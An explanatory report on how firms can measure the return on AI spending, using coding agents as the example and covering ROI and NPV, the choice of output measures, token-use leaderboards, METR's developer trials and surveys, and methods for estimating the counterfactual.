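# Measuring the return on enterprise AI, with coding agents as the test case

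## What a return on AI spending is

Most people who use artificial intelligence (AI) at work report that it makes them more productive, but most firms that use it do not report any effect on profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents a McKinsey survey in which 80 percent of respondents reported a personal productivity gain, while 37 percent credited AI with any part of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT, a standard measure of operating profit).

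Both answers can be true because they concern different quantities. A worker's productivity is the number of tasks completed per hour, while return on investment (ROI) compares the money a firm gained because it deployed an AI system with what the deployment cost. The deployment may be a chatbot subscription for office staff, a system that answers customers' letters, or a tool that writes software. The gain is hard to measure because it is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened over the same period without the AI, which nobody observes.

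### ROI, payback and net present value

Suppose a firm pays €120,000 to set up an AI tool that handles supplier invoices, and then €20,000 a year to run it. The tool cuts the firm's other spending by €70,000 a year for three years. ROI is the gain minus the full cost, divided by that cost:

$$\text{ROI} = \frac{\text{gain} - \text{cost}}{\text{cost}} = \frac{210{,}000 - 180{,}000}{180{,}000} \approx 17\%$$

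People use the term loosely. An accountant who subtracts the running costs from the savings and then divides by the set-up cost alone gets 25 percent for the same tool. In Deloitte's *AI ROI*, a 2025 study based on interviews and a survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, one executive describes projects with "a 100% ROI" in which every euro invested brought back two to three euros a year. Getting two euros back on one is a 100 percent return, but getting three back is 200 percent. If the benefits continue for a second year at no further cost, the range becomes 300 to 500 percent. An ROI figure therefore means little unless readers know what period it covers and what was counted as a cost.

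The payback period is the time a firm needs to recover its initial outlay:

$$\text{payback} = \frac{\text{initial outlay}}{\text{net cash inflow per year}} = \frac{120{,}000}{70{,}000 - 20{,}000} = 2.4 \text{ years}$$

OpenStax's *Evaluate the Payback and Accounting Rate of Return in Capital Investment Decisions*, part of an accounting textbook, describes payback as a screening tool, with which a firm sets a maximum payback period and rejects projects that exceed it. Most of Deloitte's respondents reported a satisfactory return on a typical AI project within two to four years. Deloitte, citing Amazon's cloud business, gives seven to twelve months as the usual expectation for technology. The comparison is rough because a "satisfactory" return may mean more than recovering the money spent.

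Neither measure distinguishes a euro today from a euro in three years' time. Net present value (NPV) does, by shrinking each future sum according to how long the firm must wait for it:

$$\text{NPV} = -C_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{F_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $C_0$ is the initial outlay, $F_t$ the net cash flow in year $t$, $T$ the number of years, and $r$ the discount rate, which is the yearly return the firm could earn on another investment of similar risk. At a rate of 10 percent, the invoice tool's three yearly inflows of €50,000 are worth €45,455, €41,322 and €37,566 today, or €124,343 in total, so the NPV is €4,343. OpenStax's rule is to accept a project with a positive NPV and reject one with a negative NPV. At 15 percent the same tool has an NPV of about minus €5,800, so the firm should turn it down despite the positive ROI. The assumed lifetime matters as much as the rate. The firm never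 recovers its outlay if it scraps the tool for a better product after two years.

The inputs to all of these formulas are amounts of money. OpenStax counts a saving as a cash inflow when spending falls, as when new equipment cuts a firm's production costs from $120,000 to $80,000 a year. An hour that an employee saves is not a cash inflow on its own, because the firm still pays the same salary.

### From time saved to profit

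Any claim that AI pays off depends on four steps: the AI saves time on a task, the firm gets more or better output, its revenue rises or its costs fall, and its profit goes up. A gain at one step can fail to produce a gain at the next, so evidence for an early step does not establish the later ones.

Workers may not use the time AI saves them. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. They asked how much time AI had saved on each task and, separately, how much the workers now produced if their earlier output was 100. People who had used AI in the previous week had cut their working time by 3.8 percent on average, but there was almost no correlation (0.008) between time saved and change in output. If workers had put all the saved time back into work, output should have risen by roughly one percent for each percent of time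 saved. The estimated increase was zero, with a standard error of 0.16. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mostly as slack during the working day, which makes sense for salaried people with a fixed amount to get done.

That result needs some caution, partly because both quantities are workers' own estimates, and errors in such estimates pull a correlation towards zero. More than a third of users also reported that their output had fallen. Suh and Oh attribute this to inexperience with the tools, though some people may have misread the question.

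Even when output rises, the firm may have no use for the extra. A marketing team that drafts product descriptions twice as fast gains little if the shop has the same number of products to describe. Extra output can also create work for the people who have to read it, and some respondents to the McKinsey survey reported feeling overwhelmed by the volume of AI output. To cut costs with the time saved, a firm has to employ fewer people, skip a hire or stop paying a contractor. Only 14 percent of respondents at firms using AI reported that it had helped to shrink the workforce over the past year.

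Some studies measure outcomes further along the chain. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retail platform, where AI raised the share of visitors who bought something, with no sign of more returned goods or worse ratings. This is good evidence of increased revenue. The paper cautions that the figures are sales gains, not profit or a full return on investment, which would also require subtracting the cost of the extra goods and of the AI.

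Competition can take away a firm's remaining gain from AI. Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1994), in *The Three Faces of IT Value*, made this argument about computers. If every firm in an industry can buy a productive input, and new firms can enter freely, none of them gains a lasting advantage from it. Prices fall until profits are back to normal, and customers get the benefit. A firm keeps more of the gain only if something holds rivals back, such as a patent or economies of scale. Hitt and Brynjolfsson examined computer spending at 367 large firms between 1988 and 1992. Computers added more to output than they cost, even assuming that holding them cost 34 percent of their value each year. But the study found no clear link between computer spending and profits or share prices.

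A firm whose profit stays flat after it adopts AI can still have earned a return. If rivals adopt AI and cut their prices, the firm's profit would have fallen had it not adopted AI too, and its return is the difference between the flat profit and that lower one. Some of the executives Deloitte interviewed reason this way, saying that if they do not invest, somebody else will. The logic is sound, but an avoided loss does not appear in any firm's accounts, so it could be used to justify almost any budget.

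### Labour productivity

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. For whole countries, the OECD's *Cross-country comparisons of labour productivity levels* divides gross domestic product by hours worked, or by employment where hours data are missing. A firm that sells many different things cannot easily add up its physical output, so economists often use revenue per worker.

*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) does this with a survey of nearly 750 financial executives. It subtracts growth in employment from the growth in revenue that each executive attributes to AI, so 3 percent more revenue with 1 percent more staff counts as a 2 percent rise in labour productivity. The executives' answers on revenue and employment imply that AI raised productivity by 0.6 percent in 2025, a third of the 1.8 percent they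 estimated on average when asked directly.

Labour productivity can rise without raising profit. Suppose a firm with 100 employees uses AI to increase its revenue from €20 million to €21 million with the same staff. Revenue per worker rises 5 percent, but if the materials for the extra sales cost €600,000 and the AI costs €400,000, profit stays the same. Falling prices can also hide a productivity gain. If employees make 10 percent more goods but each sells for 9 percent less, revenue is about the same as before.

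Profit can also rise while output per worker stays the same. If AI enables less experienced, lower-paid employees to do the same work equally well, the payroll shrinks and profit rises. A firm may also build software it would otherwise have bought. In the McKinsey survey, 32 percent of respondents said their organisation had skipped one or more purchases of software products or features, since AI coding tools allowed its own staff to make them. Where building is cheaper, profit rises and revenue per worker does not change.

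### Who receives the gain

A deployment can be a poor investment for the firm that pays for it and still benefit the workers who use it. In the Korean survey, workers who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even after Suh and Oh allowed for changes in output.

Customers benefit when prices fall or quality improves. Economists measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* estimates that computers and related technology produced 50 to 70 billion dollars of net value in the United States in 1987, and that such investments generated about three times their cost in value. The method assumes that buyers valued their purchases correctly, so it cannot detect money that firms wasted on computers they overrated.

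A firm's return can also exceed the benefit to the economy. A retailer that uses AI to write better advertisements may earn a high ROI by winning customers from a competitor. The competitor loses most of what the retailer gains, and total output hardly changes. Adding up the returns of successful firms would therefore overstate AI's benefit to the economy. If an industry earned no profit from AI but its customers paid less, its returns would understate that benefit.

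### Coding agents and the terms that go with them

Much of the field evidence on AI at work comes from programming. Developers write a program as text files of instructions in a formal language. The files for one product are its codebase, which they keep in a repository, a store that also records every change.

Early AI tools for developers suggested the rest of a line of code after the developer typed the beginning. Chat assistants can write a whole block of code from a request in ordinary language, but the developer still has to paste it into the right file, run it and tell the assistant about any errors.

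A coding agent carries out those steps itself. *The End of Code Review* (2026) defines it as a language model inside a loop, with tools for reading and writing files, running commands and running tests. Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax on orders from Norway, and a developer describes the problem to the agent in one sentence. The agent finds the tax calculation in the codebase and edits it. It then runs the shop's tests, which are small programs that check whether the code gives the right answers. It reads any error messages and edits again, until it reaches the goal or hits a preset limit. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer's role as moving from driver to reviewer.

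Other kinds of AI agent typically choose from a fixed set of actions. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent that can read a balance and withdraw, deposit or transfer money. A coding agent can write and run a new script when it needs an action outside that set, which makes it useful outside software development too.

These tools now overlap. GitHub Copilot became popular as a completion tool and has since added an agent mode, and the code editor Cursor has gone from chat to agent. A study of "Copilot users" may therefore be about completion or agents, depending on when the researchers collected their data.

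AI providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. They charge for the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. An agent reads many files and rereads its own earlier steps on each pass through the loop, so a single task can use far more tokens, and cost far more, than a question to a chatbot.

When a change is ready, the developer or the agent submits it as a pull request, a proposal to alter the codebase that shows the affected lines before and after, much like a contract with tracked changes. In code review, a reviewer, usually another developer, checks the proposal for mistakes and security holes and either asks for corrections or accepts it. An accepted pull request can be merged into the codebase, but customers see the change only once the firm releases a new version.

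Agents now take the same route. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) describes GitHub's system, in which an agent copies the repository, works in a separate environment, runs the tests and opens a pull request for a person to review. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count by Li and colleagues of more than 456,000 pull requests from five coding agents over six months. *The End of Code Review* argues that agents should take over the reviewing as well, but *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) describes a widening gap between how fast agents deliver code and how far anyone has verified it. As long as people review the code, every pull request from an agent takes up some of a developer's paid time, whether or not the firm uses the code.

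## Choosing what to count as output

Before a firm can estimate what it gained from a coding agent, it has to decide what to count. The possible measures range from workers' saved time to the firm's profit. Hours saved change within days of a rollout, but they aren't a financial gain in themselves. Revenue is measured in money, but it changes for so many other reasons that a small effect of AI can't be detected in it.

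| Measure | What it misses | How people can inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Hours saved | Whether the work was worth doing, and what people did with the free time | Overstate how long the job would have taken without AI |
| Tasks finished | Differences in size and difficulty | Split one task into several, or pick the easy ones |
| Lines of code | Whether anyone needs the code | Let the agent write at length |
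| Merged pull requests | Size, importance and faults that appear later | Submit one change as five |
| Releases | How much each release contains | Release smaller pieces more often |
| Revenue | Cost savings, internal tools and the cost of making the extra sales | Credit AI with sales that would have happened anyway |

Lines of code are easy to collect and probably the worst of the six. A developer who replaces 300 tangled lines with 40 clear ones has improved the product, and the count goes down. METR (2026), a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, worked through what an eightfold rise in code would mean for researchers at the AI company Anthropic. It assumed that they spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI does not help with the other half. A standard economic formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, treats code and other work as two ingredients of the result, so that extra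 code adds less and less when the other work stays the same. It gives a productivity gain of

$$8^{0.5} \approx 2.83$$

The estimate drops to between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. That range is still based on the assumption that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. METR doubts this, partly because AI-written code may be wordier.

Merged pull requests are a better measure of output, because someone has at least accepted the work. But they can range from a typo correction to a rebuilt payment system. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tries to correct for this in the public codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For each of 7,524 merged pull requests, it had three AI models estimate how long one experienced engineer, working alone and without AI, would need to reproduce the net change. A developer should then gain little by splitting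 a change into five pull requests, since the five estimates should add up to roughly the original. The estimates do not measure whether the change was worth that many hours to anybody.

Hours saved are hard to measure. When a developer runs four agents at once and answers email while they work, it is unclear how many hours to count toward each task. The number of hours a task would have taken without AI is also a guess.

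Releases and revenue are closer to what the firm wants, but they can miss gains from AI. A company that releases software every Friday will have the same number of releases even if each one contains twice as much. If its revenue is €20 million and normally varies by 5 percent, or €1 million, from year to year, an extra €100,000 due to AI will not show. A team that maintains the payroll system has no revenue to measure.

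### Ranking staff by token use

Some firms have used the number of tokens each employee consumes as a proxy for output, although it is an input. Executives promoted this practice, known as "tokenmaxxing", for a few months in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026). At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard of token use called Claudeonomics. Fortune (2026) reported in April that it went offline two days after the press found out about it. Meta said the employee had decided to take it down.

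Amazon's leaderboard, Kirorank, scored employees on their activity on the company's own AI coding platform. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in May that employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the ranking. Some admitted this to 404 Media, including one who had started cheating after managers complained of too little AI use. Amazon closed the leaderboard that month, officially because it had achieved its purpose of encouraging people to use AI. But a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, reportedly told staff that it had created extra costs and asked them not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI", according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*.

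In October an Amazon engineering executive, Terk Terkowitz, wrote in a memo that token counts and lines of code are "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. He also wrote that they correlate well with the outputs that matter, and that managers may use them with care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). These claims can both be true, because heavy users may well produce more as long as nobody has a reason to inflate the count. The correlation weakens once a ranking depends on the count, an effect economists call Goodhart's law.

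Terkowitz suggested that managers compare the lightest and heaviest AI users on a team and check whether the heaviest users' output is rising accordingly. This is sensible, but it requires a separate measure of output, because token counts don't measure output even when people report them honestly.

### Speed and value

An accurate count of hours saved can still overstate the gain. Suppose a worker uses AI to build a dashboard in 2 hours that would have taken 20 by hand, but the firm would value it at no more than 3 hours of the worker's ordinary work.

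$$\text{time saved} = 20 - 2 = 18 \text{ hours}$$

$$\text{value gained} = 3 - 2 = 1 \text{ hour of ordinary work}$$

The second figure is the right one for a return on investment, because without AI the worker would not have spent 20 hours on a dashboard worth 3 hours of ordinary work. She would have spent the 2 hours it took with AI on ordinary work instead. If an hour of ordinary work is worth €50, the firm gained €50, but a report based on time saved would put the gain at €900. If the dashboard had been worth only 1 hour of ordinary work, the firm would have lost an hour, and the report would still show 18 hours saved.

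In a May note, METR (2026) calls such jobs "Cadillac tasks". People take them on only because AI has made them quick to do, and the gain in value is far smaller than the gain in speed. METR distinguishes three quantities that people often confuse when they discuss AI's effect on productivity. The first is the speed-up on old tasks, the work a person would do in a typical day without AI. The second is the speed-up on new tasks, the work the same person chooses once AI is available. The third is the increase in the value of what the person produces.

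In METR's example, an engineer works an eight-hour day and writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and so produces four documents and eight pull requests.

$$\text{old tasks: } \frac{4 + 4}{4 + 2} = 1.33 \qquad \text{new tasks: } \frac{4 + 8}{4 + 4} = 1.5$$

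The old workload took 8 hours and now takes 6, while the new workload takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 before. The increase in value is between 33 and 50 percent, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for extra documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to about 5.66, or 41 percent.

The gap between the three figures widens as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If the pull request in METR's example becomes five times faster instead of twice as fast, and each task takes five hours without AI, the figures become 67, 124 and 200 percent. Developers now use agents for projects that would have taken days or weeks by hand, so the gap may be even larger in practice.

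Under METR's assumptions, the gain on old tasks is at most the gain in value, which is at most the gain on new tasks. Measuring the gain on old tasks leaves out the benefit of shifting towards work that AI does well. The new tasks include some that nobody would have attempted by hand, so the hours they "would have taken" are inflated. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives the underlying model, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The time a task takes works like a price, and economists already use the same inequalities to bound the effect of price changes on consumers.

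A firm can get a rough lower bound on the gain in value by timing people on last year's typical workload, and a rough upper bound by timing them on this year's workload. The bounds hold only if people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time well. METR says their order can reverse otherwise.

The choice of tasks also affects estimates for whole economies. METR examines one by Tamkin and McCrory (2025), who put the productivity gain from the Claude chatbot at roughly 17 percent. They found that people regularly use Claude for about 11 percent of work tasks, weighted by wages, and estimated that it makes those tasks five times faster. The fivefold figure comes from requests people chose to give Claude, such as translating a paragraph into French. METR doubts that the rest of an interpreter's or translator's work has sped up as much, and thinks 17 percent is probably too high.

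Experiments with coding agents have the same problem. Some developers in a METR trial said they attempted different types of task once they had agents. METR (2026) therefore warned that differences in time within the study may not reflect differences in value.

### Asking workers about value

METR then tried asking people about value directly. Between February and April 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, among them 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It published the results in May. One question concerned speed, or how much longer the respondent's tasks would take without AI. Three others concerned value, and the Financial Times' *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?* reprints their wording. In paraphrase, they were:

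- If your team had to replace you with people just like you but without AI, how many would it need?
- How many months would you have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- What fraction of the value you deliver could you still produce if AI tools became unavailable?

The median answer was 3x on speed and ranged from 1.4x to 2x across the value questions. METR predicted the direction of this difference, which is large enough to change an investment decision. A firm that used the speed answer to measure its gain in output would count a 200 percent increase, while the same people's answers on value imply 40 to 100 percent.

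METR had expected a wider gap. In its example, an academic uses AI for 4 hours of a 40-hour week to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, the speed-up for the whole week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times, though the website may hardly matter.

The answers on value are not very reliable either. Someone who could produce half as much value without AI should also say that last month's work would have taken two months without it, but METR found a meaningful discrepancy between answers to the two questions. Value is harder to picture than time, and respondents differed on which version of the question felt natural.

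The respondents also don't represent technical workers in general. METR recruited a convenience sample through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI or unusually strong ones. Half the sample regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When asked about value, METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any subgroup. They know about METR's 2025 trial, in which developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but they may also have overcorrected, or have jobs in which AI helps less.

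METR also informally checked the claims of the seven people who reported a gain of at least ten times on two or more value questions, and confirmed none of them. It could inspect public work by two of the seven, and was confident that both had overstated the increase. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not fit its sense of what agents can do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or volume than in value. It had too little information on the remaining two.

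I would not put such a number into an ROI formula, and the reason is not only exaggeration.

A worker often cannot see what colleagues and customers do with the work afterwards. The Financial Times column objects that individual gains need not add up to a gain for the firm, because companies are interdependent systems.

Self-reports still have some uses, since they cost little and can cover work that leaves no records. Workers can describe where AI fails them or which tasks they have taken on since they got it, and a firm can use those answers to decide what to measure properly. Repeating a question with the same wording may also show a trend. METR's respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on memory, so it would be better to ask the same people again each year, which METR wants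 to do. METR also recommends asking managers, who may be less biased about the value their staff produce.

### What researchers have counted

Researchers have not settled on a set of measures. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and industry reports on AI coding assistants and found 187 different markers of productivity or related concepts, though a single study typically used five. A marker is anything a study uses as evidence, from a count of code changes to a remark in an interview.

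Even studies of the same outcome are hard to compare. Researchers have measured the time to finish a task in seconds, in percentage changes and on agreement scales. Some record how long a pull request waits for approval, and others record how long it waits to be merged, which may happen days later. Wittig and colleagues could therefore compare only the direction of most results, not their size.

Of the results based on people's perceptions, 71 percent were positive and 7 percent were negative, compared with 55 percent and 14 percent of those based on objective measures. Part of the difference may come from how researchers phrase their questions. Someone who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse, and the answer doesn't show which. The comparison is only exploratory, because many results come from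 the same papers. Perceived and objective markers also often cover different outcomes, so the 16-point gap in positive results does not measure how much developers exaggerate.

To find evidence that a narrow search for "productivity" would miss, Wittig and colleagues used SPACE, a framework that Forsgren and colleagues published in 2021. Its name comes from five dimensions of developers' work:

- **Satisfaction and well-being:** whether developers like their work and how much stress it causes them.
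- **Performance:** whether the software does what it should.
- **Activity:** counts of things done, such as pull requests.
- **Communication and collaboration:** how well people work together, for instance in code review.
- **Efficiency and flow:** whether work proceeds without delays and interruptions.

Most measures that firms can collect automatically are measures of activity. If an agent doubles the number of pull requests and leaves the reviewers exhausted, a firm that tracks activity alone will record a success. The research has also overlooked well-being, which did not appear among the markers in the 27 papers that set out to study productivity. Wittig and colleagues found it only after widening the search.

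A firm does not need to measure all five dimensions in detail, but it should draw on more than one.

### A procedure for choosing measures before a rollout

1. Name the result that would be worth money, and pick the measure closest to it. If the firm hopes to stop paying a contractor to maintain its returns system, that measure is the contractor's monthly bill.
2. Add one measure that responds within weeks, such as merged pull requests weighted by estimated effort.
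3. Add another that gets worse when people inflate the early measure. Hours spent on code review and faults reported by customers are both suitable.
4. Write a short survey for workers and their managers. Ask about value as well as speed, include a question on stress, and let people answer that AI has made things worse.
5. Define every measure in writing, including whether the clock on a pull request stops at approval or at merging. Start recording before anyone gets the tool, because nobody can reconstruct a survey answer or an hour of review afterwards.
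6. Record token use as a cost, and keep all the measures out of individual rankings and pay decisions.

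## Estimating what would have happened without AI

Suppose a software firm merges 400 pull requests in the year before it buys a coding agent and 460 in the year after, a rise of 15 percent. Over the same period, similar firms without AI increase their output by 9 percent. If the firm would have grown at the same rate without the agent, it would have merged 436 pull requests in the second year.

$$460 - (400 \times 1.09) = 24 \qquad \frac{24}{436} \approx 5.5\%$$

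A before-and-after comparison credits the agent with all 60 extra pull requests, two and a half times the better estimate.

Many other things can raise output in the year a firm adopts AI. Developers hired the previous year have learned the codebase. A new manager may have bought the agent and also reorganised the teams. A large customer may have asked for dozens of small changes, each counted as a pull request. The season also matters over shorter periods. A team that compares March with December will probably find a gain whatever tools it uses.

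The same influences can hide a real gain. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) mentions two small before-and-after studies that found no change in how much code developers committed, and warns that seasonal differences can distort such comparisons.

Comparing users with non-users in the same months deals with the season, but the keenest staff tend to adopt first. At Microsoft, engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week before the rollout had 34 percent higher odds of trying a new agent than those who had created none, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues found. Selection bias is the error that arises when people who use AI, or the tasks they give it, differ from the rest in ways that affect the result. Suppose users merge 12 pull requests a month and non-users merge 8, but the users would have merged 11 without the agent:

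$$\underbrace{12 - 8}_{\text{observed gap}} = \underbrace{12 - 11}_{\text{effect of the agent}} + \underbrace{11 - 8}_{\text{selection bias}}$$

Nobody can observe the 11. Researchers have several ways to estimate it, and each relies on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm.

### Randomising tasks

The most direct way to remove selection bias is to randomly choose which tasks people do with AI. The tasks done with and without AI will then differ in difficulty only by chance. This method assumes that people submit their usual tasks, finish them all and follow the assignment.

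*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial that used this design. Sixteen developers completed 246 real tasks in large public codebases they had worked on for an average of five years. Each developer listed tasks of up to about two hours and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not raise their task count by splitting one job into three.

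METR measured the change in working time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

In the trial, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI than without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed that it had cut their time by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a 39 percent reduction, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38 percent.

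A simple comparison of average times gives +34 percent. By chance, however, the tasks with AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts of how long they would take by hand. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

$$\log T_i = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AI}_i + \delta \log \hat{T}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the time task $i$ took, $\text{AI}_i$ is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and $\hat{T}_i$ is the forecast time without AI. The coefficient $\beta$ measures the effect of AI among tasks with the same forecast, and $\varepsilon_i$ is what the other terms do not explain. Adjusting for the forecast is fair because the developers made it before the coin flip, so the assignment could not have influenced it.

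The developers reported their own working times, but screen recordings showed nearly the same slowdown (25 percent, against 24 percent for reported times on the same tasks). METR also checked 54 recordings of tasks where AI was not allowed and found developers using it in only 3. Two plausible causes of the slowdown are that developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions in the code editor Cursor, and that they knew their codebases so well that the AI had little to add.

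This result is now dated, since most of the work took place in February and March 2025, with models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Becker and colleagues cautioned at the time that the result might not hold for newer tools or unfamiliar code. One developer also told them he or she was unlikely to join another such trial, because it would mean doing half the work without AI.

### How METR's follow-up broke down

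METR began a second trial in August 2025, using much the same method, with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The following February, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the trial gave an unreliable signal of AI's effect.

| Group | Estimated change in task time | 95% interval | Time for a one-hour task |
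|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 minutes |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 minutes |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 minutes |

Both follow-up estimates are negative, which suggests developers were faster with AI. But both intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no effect or a small slowdown.

Retellings often get this result wrong, partly because METR's phrase "a speedup of -18%" sounds like a slowdown. *Vibe Coding*, a 2026 review, states that the follow-up left the original developers' estimate "essentially unchanged", which would be true only if −18 percent meant slower. Other retellings overstate the result. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, corrects posts that presented an 18 percent productivity boost as METR's finding.

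The design stopped working mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it.

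A small example shows how much this can matter. A developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 9 hours each and the other five to 2 hours each.

$$\text{all ten: } \frac{45 + 10}{100} - 1 = -45\% \qquad \text{first five only: } \frac{45}{50} - 1 = -10\%$$

If the developer withholds the second five tasks, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent when the true figure is 45 percent. The coin flip still makes the comparison fair among the submitted tasks, but those tasks no longer represent the developer's work as a whole.

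Other problems arose after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it by hand, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers give up on the hardest tasks, the ones they finish will make working by hand seem faster than it is. Reported times were also unreliable when developers ran several agents at once. A developer who starts three agents at nine and collects the results at ten might report either an hour or twenty minutes for each task. Reporting an hour for each would hide most of the benefit of running them together.

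METR (2026) describes its estimates as probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers. That seems likely, but it assumes that the withheld tasks were ones where AI would have helped most. The developers withheld tasks on which they expected large gains, and in the 2025 trial they had expected AI to speed them up when it actually slowed them down.

The follow-up data give some reason to trust those expectations. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, estimates a 6 percent speed-up over the whole sample. The speed-up was 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save more than about an hour, and 5 percent on the rest, though TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a larger difference. TFD gets a speed-up of about 20 percent by assuming that half the tasks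 and developers were missing and would have had gains near the top of the observed range. Reanalysis can't check this assumption, because the data don't include tasks that nobody submitted.

### Giving everybody the same task

A researcher can prevent people from withholding tasks by choosing the task for them. METR did this in a later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (published on 30 November 2026), and avoided refusals by letting every participant use AI. METR randomly assigned each person to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same script run faster. The script fine-tunes an existing AI model, which means it trains the model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

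This is the gain from a newer model over an older one, so it cannot be compared with the 2025 result. It also comes from a single task that had an easily measured result and plenty of room for improvement. A firm with a queue of vague requests from its sales department may gain much less.

Trials that include a group without AI may become rarer. METR (2026) suggests that they could become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. As a remedy, the LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes reusing old records of how long tasks took people before they had AI, provided that the tasks are not in the models' training data. Many firms have similar records, but these seldom show how many hours someone spent on a job.

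If a firm's developers already have one agent and the firm is considering a more expensive one, the relevant comparison is between the two agents, so it may not need a group without AI. A comparison with no AI matters when the firm wants to know the return on its whole AI budget.

### Randomising people or teams

An employer can randomly choose which developers get the agent first. Those developers can then use it on any task, so there is no reason to withhold tasks from the study. This design would lead more people to refuse to take part in METR's studies, which rely on volunteers, because some would have to give up AI completely. Employers have less trouble with refusals, though staff without a licence may use a private account.

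The design assumes that one person's AI use does not affect another person's output, but code review often breaks that assumption. A developer with an agent sends more pull requests to colleagues, and if those colleagues have no agent, the extra reviewing cuts into their own work. This widens the gap between the two groups and exaggerates the agent's benefit. Randomising whole teams keeps most of this effect within a team, but a firm has far fewer teams than developers, so the estimate is less precise.

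Small numbers are the usual reason such trials fail. Suppose output differs between developers with a standard deviation of 50 percent of the average, and 100 developers are split equally between the groups. The standard error of the estimated gain is

$$50 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{50} + \frac{1}{50}} = 10 \text{ percentage points}$$

The 95 percent interval then extends about 20 points either side of the estimate, so the firm could easily miss a gain of 10 percent. Records from before the rollout can narrow the interval. If developers' earlier output has a correlation of 0.8 with their later output, adjusting for it multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, and the interval shrinks to about 12 points either side. With 400 developers it would shrink to about 6 points either side, which is narrow enough to detect a gain of 10 percent most of the time.

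### Difference-in-differences

Most firms do not draw lots, but many roll out a tool gradually. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that got the tool with the change in a group that did not. The simplest version has two groups and two periods, as in the case of the invented firm. Suppose the average comparison firm went from 200 to 218 pull requests:

| | Before | After | Change |
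|---|---|---|---|
| With the agent | 400 | 460 | +60 (15%) |
| Without it | 200 | 218 | +18 (9%) |
| Difference | | | 42 (6 points) |

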